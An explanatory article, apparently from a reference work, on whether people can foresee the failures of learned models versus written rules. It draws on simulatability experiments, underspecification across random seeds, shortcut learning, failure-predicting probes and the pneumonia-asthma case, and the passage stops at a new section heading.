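# Can people anticipate where learned models fail, compared with explicit rules?

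## What is being compared, and how anticipation is measured

A learned model is a computer system whose behaviour comes from fitting its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, to data. An explicit rule is an instruction or condition, written in ordinary language, logic or program code, that a person can read and apply to a case. Both can be used to approve loans, filter spam or decide whether a chatbot should answer a question, and both can make mistakes. Many people believe that a careful reader can foresee where a written rule will fail, but that a learned model will fail in places nobody expected. If they are right, a developer who wants few surprises has a reason to prefer rules, even if the rules perform somewhat worse.

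### One refund, two systems

In an invented example, one shop has a sign by the till that reads "no refunds after 30 days". Another shop has no sign, but its owner has trained a classifier on 5,000 of her staff's past refund decisions. The classifier takes the number of days since the purchase, the price, the type of goods and the customer's message, and outputs either "refund" or "refuse".

A customer meant to come in on day 30 but was in hospital, so she comes in on day 34. The sign sets a 30-day limit with no exceptions, so under the written rule she gets nothing. Anyone who had read the sign could have predicted this. But if the owner put it up to stop people from returning a coat after wearing it all winter, he may well regard this refusal as a mistake. The case would then be a gap, meaning a case in which following the rule as written gives no answer, or an answer its author would not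 have wanted.

Nobody can tell by inspecting the classifier what it will do with the same customer. Perhaps the staff used to make exceptions for people who gave a good reason, and the fitted parameters reproduce that habit. Or perhaps the word "hospital" appeared in the old messages only beside orders for surgical stockings, which the staff never took back, and the classifier will refuse the customer because of that coincidence in the data. The owner could find out in a second by running the request through the system, but she would then be observing the output rather than anticipating it, and she would have to think of the hospital case before she could try it.

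The popular claim confuses the question of what a system will do with the question of whether its owner wanted that. A reader can work out what a short rule will do, and is surprised only if that behaviour turns out to be unwelcome. With the classifier, the reader doesn't know what it will do or whether the owner would want it. In informal comparisons, people often set how easily a reader can apply a rule against how hard it is to imagine everything a model might get wrong, which is a different and much harder task.

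### Five tasks that go by one name

Researchers who write about "predicting failure" have at least four tasks in mind, and forecasting the effects of training makes a fifth.

| Task | The request put to a person in the shop |
|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Here is a new request. Will the classifier refund it? |
| Counterfactual simulation | The classifier refused this request. Would it still refuse if the message did not mention a hospital? |
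| Saying which inputs will fail | Which of these 100 requests will the classifier get wrong? |
| Producing an input that fails | Write a request that the classifier will get wrong. |
| Forecasting the effect of training | The owner plans to retrain the classifier on last winter's decisions. What will it do differently afterwards? |

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) named the two simulation tasks in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* and proposed them as tests of explanations. In their forward task, a person has to give the model's output "regardless of the true output", so knowing the correct answer is not enough. In their counterfactual task, the person had to say what change to the input would produce a desired output, which is harder than the version in the table. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead asked people to predict the output on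 an input that the researchers had already edited, because that is easier to run on a large scale. Most later work uses their version.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out the current version of the test. A model M receives a context c and a question q, and returns an answer y. The researchers keep c but replace q to form an altered input x′, and a predictor tries to predict M's answer to x′. In the first phase, the predictor sees the original input, y and x′. In the second phase, the predictor also sees an explanation of y. The difference between the two scores measures how much the explanation helps. The first score matters more for anticipation because it measures how well the predictor does from the example alone.

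The remaining tasks require other kinds of knowledge. To predict which requests the classifier will get wrong, a person needs some idea of how it behaves and what the right decision is. Producing a failing input is easier because the person chooses what to try and needs only one success. It also reveals less, because finding one bad refusal does not map the failure region, the whole set of inputs on which the system goes wrong, and someone who finds none in an hour might have found one with more time. Someone making a forecast about training cannot try anything out on the system, because it does not exist yet.

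Finding a gap in a written rule means producing an input on which the rule fails. Anyone comparing a result on rules with a result on learned models should therefore first check whether the people in both studies had the same task.

### What counts as a good score

Suppose the classifier decides 100 requests, 90 of them correctly by the owner's standard, and people predict whether it will get each one right or wrong. A person who knows nothing about the classifier and marks every request "right" scores 90% but finds none of the ten failures. A better-informed person marks 20 requests as failures and is correct about 8 of them. She finds most of the failures but scores only 86%, because she also has 12 false alarms and 2 misses. Forward simulation has the same problem. Someone who knows the shop's refund practice and assumes the classifier will always follow it predicts 90 of the 100 outputs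 correctly but anticipates none of the failures.

Changing the mix of failures and successes fixes this. If the test contains ten of each, the person who always writes "right" falls to 50%, the chance level (the score that guessing would get on this test). The better-informed person gets about 83% if she keeps the same rates of hits and false alarms.

Hase and Bansal asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of two small neural networks (learned models made of layers of simple numerical units). One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used personal records to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The networks were right on about 81% and 83% of test cases, so on an ordinary sample a student could have scored about that well by guessing the true answer and ignoring the network. To prevent this, the researchers used equal numbers of correct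 and incorrect outputs. Before seeing any explanations, the students correctly predicted about 70% of outputs in forward simulation and 63% in counterfactual simulation. Both results were above the chance level of 50%, but a raw score on unbalanced data would have made the students seem considerably better at anticipating the networks.

In a balanced test, half the items are failures and the participants know it, so 63% is not the rate at which users would predict the system correctly in ordinary use.

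The chance level also depends on which shortcuts work on a test. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no questions that the researchers had altered. They told the volunteers to give the model's answer rather than their own. Without explanations, the volunteers got 61.4% right, while random guessing would get 50%. Many of them repeated the model's answer to the original question, which works when the change is slight. They scored 82% on questions where only a quantifier changed, such as "Do all birds fly?" becoming "Do some birds fly?", but 36% on questions that reversed a premise, which is worse than random guessing. A different mix of alterations could have put the average almost anywhere between 36% and 82%.

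A test can also let people skip inputs. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) defined simulation precision as the share of altered inputs on which a person's prediction matches the model's output, counting only inputs for which the person judged that the model's explanation implied some answer. For example, a person who made predictions on 40 of 100 inputs and got 36 right would have a precision of 90%. If she had to answer all 100 and tossed a coin for the other 60, she would get about 66% right. The higher figure measures how far she can trust her predictions when she has one, and the lower figure measures how much of the system's behaviour she can predict.

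### The claim in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim is that people foresee the gaps in rules but not the failures of learned models. Evidence that readers miss many of a rule's gaps, or that people predict a model's mistakes well above chance, would count against it. The weak form is only that people do better with rules, other things being equal. Because this is a comparison, evidence about learned models alone cannot settle it, however poorly people predict those models' failures. The weak form could also hold for one question and fail for the other. For example, a reader may be certain that the sign means a refusal on day 34 but never think of hospitals.

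An opposing view to both forms is that written rules surprise even the people who wrote them once there are enough rules. Suppose the sign had two more lines, "faulty goods may come back within a year" and "no refunds on sale items". If a customer brought in a faulty sale item on day 40, the text would support both giving and refusing a refund, so even the question of what the system will do would no longer have a plain answer.

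Something like this has happened to OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document on how the company's models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had language models write several hundred thousand requests that set one value against another. Three AI judges then checked five OpenAI models' answers against the full text of the spec. A majority of the judges faulted all five answers in 0.7% of the cases where the models disagreed least and 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most. When the researchers read cases with high disagreement, they found principles in the spec that contradicted each other or allowed several readings.

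The judges also applied the text differently from one another. Pairs of judges agreed about 70% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.42. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so these figures imply that judges assigning verdicts at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed in roughly 48% of cases, since (0.70 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) ≈ 0.42.

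This is good evidence that a long rule set has many gaps, but weaker evidence that nobody could have foreseen them, because the researchers did not first ask careful human readers to look for them. The judges are also learned models, so some of the disagreement may come from the judges rather than the document.

### A developer's statement of the trade-off

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic's Claude language models should behave, compares clear rules with trained judgment. According to the document, rules offer "up-front transparency and predictability", make violations easier to spot, and make manipulation harder. But they "often fail to anticipate every situation" and lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly where they do not serve their purpose. Judgment can adapt to new situations, but "at some expense of predictability,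 transparency, and evaluability". The document generally favors judgment, but keeps firm rules for cases where errors would be very damaging, where judgment may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a commitment would invite manipulation.

This matches the two questions from the refund shop. Rules do well on what the system will do but badly on whether anyone wanted that, and judgment does the reverse. This view differs slightly from the popular claim, because the authors expect rules to be applied predictably but still to meet situations their writers did not foresee. They offer it as the reasoning behind a design, not as an experimental result.

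The constitution also works differently from the sign by the till. Yuval Shany, in a commentary on it, reads it as mostly broad standards rather than clear-cut rules, and a standard such as "refund customers who had a good reason" already leaves a reader unsure what will happen on day 34. More importantly, Anthropic uses the text to train a model, so a reader knows the words but not how training on them has shaped the model. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, speaking for himself at Yale Law School in March 2026, granted that in many cases people cannot tell from the document what Claude will do. He thought stricter rules would help a bit but could not cover every case, and that much also depends on training data and methods that are not public. OpenAI similarly says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its own models can give the right outputs in training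 for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in situations that training did not include.

A written rule that a learned model applies is thus a mixed case, and it can fail in ways that neither of the two shops would see. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) showed the model Claude Haiku 5.5 a chatbot's reply that encouraged a parent to give melatonin to a ten-year-old. The model found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but found none when given the whole Model Spec, which includes that rule. Such inconsistency grew with the number of rules in every model they tested. A person reading only the rule would have had no reason to expect this inconsistency.

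### What a fair comparison would hold equal

The comparison should first hold the task constant. Both systems should decide the same refunds, wrong decisions should be identified by the same standard, and people should do the same thing with each system, either predicting its outputs or looking for its failures.

Complexity is harder to match, because both written rules and learned models can be simple or complex. An owner could fit a model to only the number of days since purchase and get a single cut-off at 31 days, which is as easy to read as the sign. A tax code consists of explicit rules, but few people could apply all of it from memory. A study that compares a one-line rule with a network of millions of parameters may therefore be measuring the effect of size. This unequal comparison is also worth studying, because people turn to learned models for jobs that no short rule can do, but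 its result would not show that learning itself makes a system harder to anticipate.

Equal access is similarly hard to define. Someone who reads the sign has the entire rule, but the students in Hase and Bansal's forward test had 16 examples of a network's outputs and could not look back at them while making their predictions. A researcher could equalise access by hiding the sign and showing people 16 past decisions made under it, or by giving people the network's parameters, which would be complete information but almost useless to a human reader. The researcher has to choose whether to equalise the information or what people can do with it, and must also let people try inputs on both systems or on neither.

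Last, the inputs for both systems should be equally unusual. The hospital case is a poor test of the rule, because its author picked it after noticing the gap in the rule. A fair test would use one procedure to draw cases for both systems, with the same share of ordinary requests and edge cases, the rare or extreme inputs that the makers may not have considered. In Hong and Roth's study, the scores of the same 28 people on the same model differed by 46 percentage points between two kinds of altered question, which is enough to create or hide a difference between rules and learned models.

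## How learned models behave on unusual inputs, and what theory can predict

Developers usually judge a learned model by its score on a test set, a random part of the collected data kept out of training. The score is a good estimate of how often the model will be right on new cases of the same kind, but a much poorer guide to how it will do on out-of-distribution inputs, those of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. This holds even for models small enough to read, because many different models can fit the same data.

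### Two classifiers with the same record

Suppose that, in the refund shop's records, every customer who came back within 30 days had a receipt and every customer who came later had lost it. The staff refunded the first group and refused the second. Two simple classifiers reproduce all of these decisions. Classifier A approves a refund for anyone who comes back within 30 days, and classifier B approves one for anyone with a receipt.

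| Request | Days since purchase | Receipt | Staff's decision | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 4 | yes | refund | refund | refund |
| Past | 27 | yes | refund | refund | refund |
| Past | 41 | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Past | 88 | no | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| New | 34 | yes | none yet | refuse | refund |

If the owner sets aside 1,000 of the 5,000 decisions as a test, both classifiers score 100%. Another 5,000 decisions of the same sort would not distinguish them either, because the two disagree only on late customers with a receipt and early customers without one, and the records contain neither.

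Real records usually leave many more cases undecided. Ten yes-or-no facts about each request allow 2^10 = 1,024 different kinds of request. If the records cover 600 of these, the other 424 could each be classified either way, so 2^424 classifiers (more than 10^127) agree with every past decision. Training produces one of them, and which one depends on the type of model, the initial values of its parameters, the order of the examples and when the developer stops training. A person could therefore study all 5,000 decisions and still not know how the model will classify the 424 kinds that the records don't cover.

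*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) formally defines this problem. The risk of a model f on a distribution P of cases is R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average penalty ℓ for the difference between the model's output f(X) and the right answer Y. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models with nearly the same risk on P. The risks of those models may differ widely on another distribution.

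Their simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two fitted numbers, the rate β at which infected people pass on the disease and the number of days D they stay infectious. If I people are infected and S are still susceptible in a population of N, the number infected changes at the rate β(I/N)S − I/D. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so this is roughly (β − 1/D)I. Early case counts therefore determine β − 1/D, but not β and D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day, but the first pair implies that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 4.5%.

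Anyone can read this model in full, so its wrong forecasts don't come from opacity. Knowledge from outside the case counts helps. An epidemiologist who knows from patients how long people stay infectious can fix the value of D and rule out most of the wrong forecasts.

### What happens when only the random seed changes

Researchers can measure underspecification by training the same model several times and changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, 50 times in this way on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary test photographs, the networks averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A network's accuracy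 on ordinary photographs gave almost no indication of its accuracy on pixelated ones. The networks varied much less on photographs with altered brightness, where the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

Language models from the same period varied even more. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences. But on pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Random guessing would score 50%.

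Researchers had partly anticipated this failure. The test came from earlier work that listed three crude habits such models were likely to pick up, including treating a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. The prediction about this habit was right, but no one could have told from the ordinary scores which copies would show it strongly.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) still found this effect when they fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. The error rates of the six versions differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new audiobook speech, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. The version with the fewest errors on audiobooks made the most on Common Voice. All six versions started from identical parameters,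 and most of the variation in a measure of unequal treatment between ethnic groups remained when the researchers switched off the other main source of randomness. The order of the training recordings is therefore the most likely cause, and no one could predict from the order of 132,553 recordings which speakers' words a model will get wrong.

More data reduces the effect of the random seed but doesn't eliminate it. When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied speech, the seed mattered less on most of their measures. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed only in their seed. Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, but the smaller ones never did. The models also agreed more reliably on frequent words than on rare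 ones. The seed therefore seems to matter least on the inputs most common in the training data, which are also the ones a developer is most likely to test.

### Shortcuts, and features that people do not notice

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) demonstrated one in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* by training a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by position instead of shape.

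Someone who looked carefully at the training pictures could have listed position as a possible rule, along with shape and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). But the pictures alone do not show which of these a network will use, so listing the candidates is not enough to anticipate a failure. An expert could have narrowed the list using the network's design, since a convolutional network, another common design, cannot use position as a shortcut.

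With real data, it is hard even to list the cues a model might use. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and to use that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions. A programmer who had never handled an X-ray probably would not have thought of the token, though a radiographer might have.

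Some shortcuts are easier to foresee because every good model will use them. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of surgical ink, which doctors draw around skin lesions they think are cancerous. The ink predicts cancer in the training data, so any model that scores as well as possible on that data must use it, and every training run should have the same defect. Someone who knows about the ink can predict the failure without knowing the random seed. When the data would support a sound rule and a shortcut equally well, runs can differ. For example, across 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT that scored sentence similarity, the correlation between the model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

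Networks can also use features that people barely perceive, such as very fine patterns in an image. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that this explains adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong. If a faint texture correlates with the label "cat" in the data, a network gains accuracy by using it. An attacker can then change the output by changing the texture, while the picture looks the same to a person. On this account, the failure surprises people because they were never aware of the feature.

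Small changes to an input can make a learned model fail even when nobody designed them to. In a letter to Communications of the ACM, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun reported tests of the obstacle detector in Baidu's self-driving software, which uses lidar, a laser sensor that records the surroundings as a cloud of points. They took frames from the system's training data, each with more than 100,000 points, and added ten random points outside the driving area. In 27 of 1,000 tests, the system missed an obstacle on the road, and in 24 of those, a single added point was enough to cause the failure. These inputs were almost identical to the training data, so a list of strange situations would not have included them.

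Theory suggests that such weak spots can be peculiar to one training run, so finding them in one copy of a model may not reveal those of the next. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network, f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx), in which the numbers in W are random and training fits only θ (σ is a fixed function applied to each unit). Two networks with different random W have the same error on ordinary cases, but a small shift of the inputs can be chosen to roughly triple the first network's error while hardly affecting the second's.

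The software engineer David Parnas replied to the letter that the danger was not limited to neural networks. He thought it exists wherever developers do not know a program's precise behaviour, and said they rarely know it even for ordinary software, because people make that software so complex and structure it so badly. His objection counts against the strong form of the popular claim, since ordinary programs consist of rules that anyone can in principle read.

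### Whether people and models fail on the same inputs

A person who knows nothing about a model's training might still anticipate its failures by asking where she would go wrong herself. This works only if people and models find the same inputs hard. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by comparing people's answers with those of 31 vision models, most of them older designs. They used pictures from 16 categories that earlier researchers had blurred, faded or otherwise distorted.

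Two observers who are both usually right will often agree for that reason alone. The researchers therefore used error consistency, which is kappa applied to whether each answer was right or wrong. If both observers are right 80% of the time, they would be both right or both wrong on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually match in this way on 84%, their error consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

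No model's errors agreed with people's nearly as much as people's errors agreed with each other's on average. Models trained on both images and text matched people best. Vision transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks, were often more accurate on clear pictures, but their errors were less like people's under mild distortion. Under heavy distortion, the transformers' errors were more like people's than the convolutional networks' were, and on very blurred or noisy pictures the error consistency between convolutional networks and people was close to zero.

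People's own errors are therefore somewhat useful for predicting a model's errors, but more useful for predicting other people's. But when a person and a model both misread a mildly distorted picture, several models chose the same wrong label as the person about as often as another person would. Participants in the study did not try to predict a model's answers, so the results show how well people could do with this strategy, not how well they do in practice.

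### Failures derived from the training objective

An expert can also reason from what a model was trained to do. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) noted that language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text. They argued that these models should therefore do better on common tasks than on rare ones, better when the correct answer is likely text, and somewhat better when the input is likely text. They expected these effects even where probability ought to make no difference, as in decoding a cipher, and tested their predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks.

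In the cipher task, the model decodes a message by moving each letter a fixed number of places back in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it gave the fluent but wrong answer "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

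| Task for GPT-4 | Easier version | Accuracy | Harder version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Answer is a likely sentence | 51% | Answer is unlikely | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is a likely sentence | 97% | Answer is unlikely | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common variant | 42% | Rare variant | 23% |
| Encode with a 13-place shift | Input is a likely sentence | 21% | Input is unlikely | 11% |

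A few lines of ordinary code would decode all of these messages, whatever the shift and however odd the sentence. Trying a few natural sentences with the usual shift would be a good check of such code, but a tester who checked GPT-4 that way would greatly overestimate its ability. By thinking of GPT-4 as a text predictor, McCoy and colleagues predicted failures that looked strange to people who thought of it as a machine for following instructions.

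This is the clearest case of predicting errors from theory, but the researchers chose tasks on which they expected errors and left the later stages of training out of their analysis. They could predict from their argument which of two conditions would be harder, but not how much harder or which sentences the model would get wrong. The percentages are for GPT-4 in 2023, before models that reason at length became common, so they are not estimates of current systems' error rates.

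### Predicting accuracy on new kinds of data

Some theory aims only at the failure rate. A classical result bounds the change in a model's accuracy when it moves from its training distribution D to a new one, D′:

|acc_D(f) − acc_D′(f)| ≤ d(D, D′),

where d measures how different the two distributions are. If d is 0.3, a model that scores 95% on familiar data could score anything from 65% to 100% on the new data, which is hardly a forecast.

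Experiments have found something much tighter. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the two accuracies across more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks. For many pairs of datasets the models fell almost exactly on a line after a probit transform:

Φ⁻¹(acc_D′) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(acc_D) + b.

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The values of a and b depend on the pair of datasets. If a = 1 and b = −0.6, for example, a model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has a predicted accuracy of about 75% on the other dataset, because Φ⁻¹(0.90) = 1.28, subtracting 0.6 gives 0.68, and Φ(0.68) is about 0.75. For a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data, the prediction is about 85%.

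The fit was often very close. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on a newly collected version of it, and 0.984 for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. A developer who has placed a few dozen models on such a line can forecast the next model's accuracy on the new data before testing it. But she needs labelled examples of the new data to draw the line, so she can't use it to predict failures in situations that nobody has met.

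Not every change in the data produces a line. Miller and colleagues also tested models that detect tumours in tissue slides, using slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse elsewhere.

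The line can hold even though the ordinary scores of the 50 retrained image networks did not predict their scores on pixelated pictures. Across models whose ordinary accuracy runs from 40% to 95%, a deviation of two points is small compared with the overall trend. The 50 networks all scored within a few tenths of a point of 75.9%, so deviations of that size would account for nearly all the variation in their scores on pixelated pictures. The line therefore helps someone compare a weak model with a strong one, but not choose between near-equals, as developers often must at the end of a project.

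A failure rate can sometimes be estimated without knowing the right answers. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) cites an earlier finding that the rate at which two training runs disagree closely tracks their error rate on familiar data, if the models' stated confidence is accurate on average. The figures from D'Amour and colleagues fit this only loosely, because disagreement rose with the error rate but understated it. Pairs of their ResNet-50 networks disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs, where the error rate was 24%, and on 51% of a harder set, where it was 74%.

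One reason is that every run makes some of the same mistakes, so these never appear as disagreement. In the BERT experiment, all 100 copies gave the wrong answer to 526 of the 9,815 ordinary test items. Comparing runs would not have exposed any of these mistakes, but anyone who had seen one copy fail on these items could have predicted that the other 99 would too.

### Automatic predictors of individual failures

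Predicting which inputs will fail is harder, and researchers have recently trained separate programs to do it. Even if no person could do the same, the programs' success shows that the information needed to predict a failure is available before the model answers.

Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, used a small classifier to predict whether a language model would misjudge an idiom, a metaphor or a metonymy (such as "Washington" for the US government). The classifier used only measures based on the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its input. One measure was surprisal, −log₂ P(word | earlier words), which is high when a word is unexpected. They scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of its warnings that were correct with the share of failures it caught, on a scale from 0 to 100.

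High scores on this scale can be misleading because a predictor that warns about every input scores 200p/(1 + p) when the model fails on a share p of inputs, or 89 when it fails on 80% of them. On one metonymy test, the researchers' predictor scored 98.9 for a model with 1 billion parameters, but so did three much cruder methods. This would happen if the model failed on almost every input and all four predictors warned about nearly every input. The results for the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, are more informative. On idioms, the crude methods scored 0 and the best version of the new predictor, which also used the idiom's position, scored 28, so the input probabilities contained some information, but not much.

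More information about likely failures is available inside the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) recorded language models' activations, the numbers their units produce, after the models had processed a question but before they began to answer. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether the answer would be right. They measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model gets right receives a higher score than a randomly chosen question it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5.

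For OpenAI's model GPT-OSS-20B with its reasoning set to low, the probe scored 0.78 on mathematics problems. A predictor that used only the question's words scored 0.68, and one that used only its length scored 0.62. The activations therefore held information about failures that these simple text features missed. The comparison does not show how well an expert would have done, because a person understands more of a question than these features capture.

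The researchers did compare the probe with one human standard, a set of difficulty ratings for contest problems based on how school students had done in the contest. At every reasoning level, the probe predicted the model's failures better than these ratings did. As the model reasoned longer, the probe's predicted difficulty also matched the human ratings less closely, with the correlation falling from about 0.65 to 0.45. A teacher's sense of which problems are hard would thus have become a worse guide to the model's failures as the model improved.

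Longer reasoning also made the failures harder for the probe to predict. Between the low and high reasoning settings, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76 at the high setting, so some of the information was probably present in a form that a weighted sum could not extract. All of these probes needed hundreds or thousands of graded answers to similar problems, and Lugoloobi and colleagues did not test whether a probe fitted to mathematics would work on programming.

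### A failure rate and a particular failure

The same figures give a rough estimate of what a user would gain. This assumes that the probe's scores for successes and failures follow two bell curves of equal width, and that the user sets the threshold to catch half of the failures. At the low setting, 134 of 1,000 questions would be failures. The probe would flag about 186 questions, and 67 of those, or roughly one in three, would be failures. At the high setting, 80 of 1,000 questions would be failures. The linear probe would have to flag about 320 questions to catch 40 of them, so one warning in eight would be correct.

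Someone using the better model could therefore forecast its failure rate on similar problems quite accurately and still have little idea which answers to distrust. The rate is enough for a company that checks invoices by machine, because it can set money aside for a known share of mistakes. But a doctor looking at a single scan needs to know whether the model is wrong about this patient, and she can't determine that from a figure of 92%.

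The sign in the refund shop presents the opposite difficulty. Its reader knows what each late customer will get, but the sign doesn't show how many of them will have a good reason for being late, so the reader may still not know how often the owner will regret the result.

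## Experiments that put rule-like and learned models side by side

Several experiments come close to a fair comparison of rules and learned models, but in most of them the rules were also learned from data. A training program can produce a flow chart or a list of conditions instead of a network, and people can read and apply it as an explicit rule even though nobody wrote it. These comparisons therefore measure what people gain from being able to read a model, but leave out what a human author would know about a rule's purpose.

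### A rule about asthma

In the 1990s, researchers in a large American health-care project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, fitted eight kinds of model, including a neural network and a program that learned rules, to the records of 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. When the models classified between 10% and 60% of patients as likely survivors, their error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

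One of the learned rules gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of dying than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that this pattern was real in the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the doctors on the project also thought people with asthma notice breathing trouble early and seek help sooner. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it could have denied asthmatic patients the intensive care that had lowered their risk.

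The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for example by retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, but they decided not to use the network because they could not tell what other such patterns it contained. For instance, pregnant women might also have survived more often because doctors treated them aggressively. The team chose logistic regression instead, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum to a probability. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see the weight and change it.

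The readable rules did not expose every such pattern. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model to the same records. It has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …,

where p is the probability of death and each f is a curve for one feature, which a doctor can inspect separately. A patient with an average risk of about 10% has a total score of −2.2. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and a score of −1.2 means a risk of about 23%. With ten extra terms for pairs of features, the model reached an AUROC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression.

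Its curves assigned a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason as with asthma. Caruana says that the rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, so the team had no warning of the chest pain pattern in the 1990s. He believes the neural network had learned it too.

Someone who reads such a model can find suspicious patterns but may need other evidence to decide whether they are errors. For example, the curve for age falls after 100. Caruana and colleagues thought this was probably due to chance, because the data included few very old patients, but it might also reflect unusually hardy people. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes edits to a similar model, notes that finding the true effect of age would take further causal experiments. Even the asthma pattern is a failure only for some uses, such as deciding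 whom to admit to hospital. An insurer estimating how many patients will survive should keep it.

*Expert-Augmented Machine Learning* (2019) turned this kind of reading into a routine check. Clinicians estimated the risk of death in groups of patients, each defined by a learned rule, and the researchers measured how far the estimates were from the actual risk in the data. A rule like the one about asthma should produce a large difference, but so could a mistake by the clinicians.

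The asthma case illustrates how a readable model can help experts anticipate a failure, but it had no comparison group. The team inferred what the network had learned from what the rule learner had found. The accounts also don't describe anyone asking the doctors, before the rule appeared, which patterns in the records might mislead a model. The doctors already knew how hospitals treated asthma, so they might have anticipated the problem without seeing a rule.

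### Working out the output of a tree, a formula and a network

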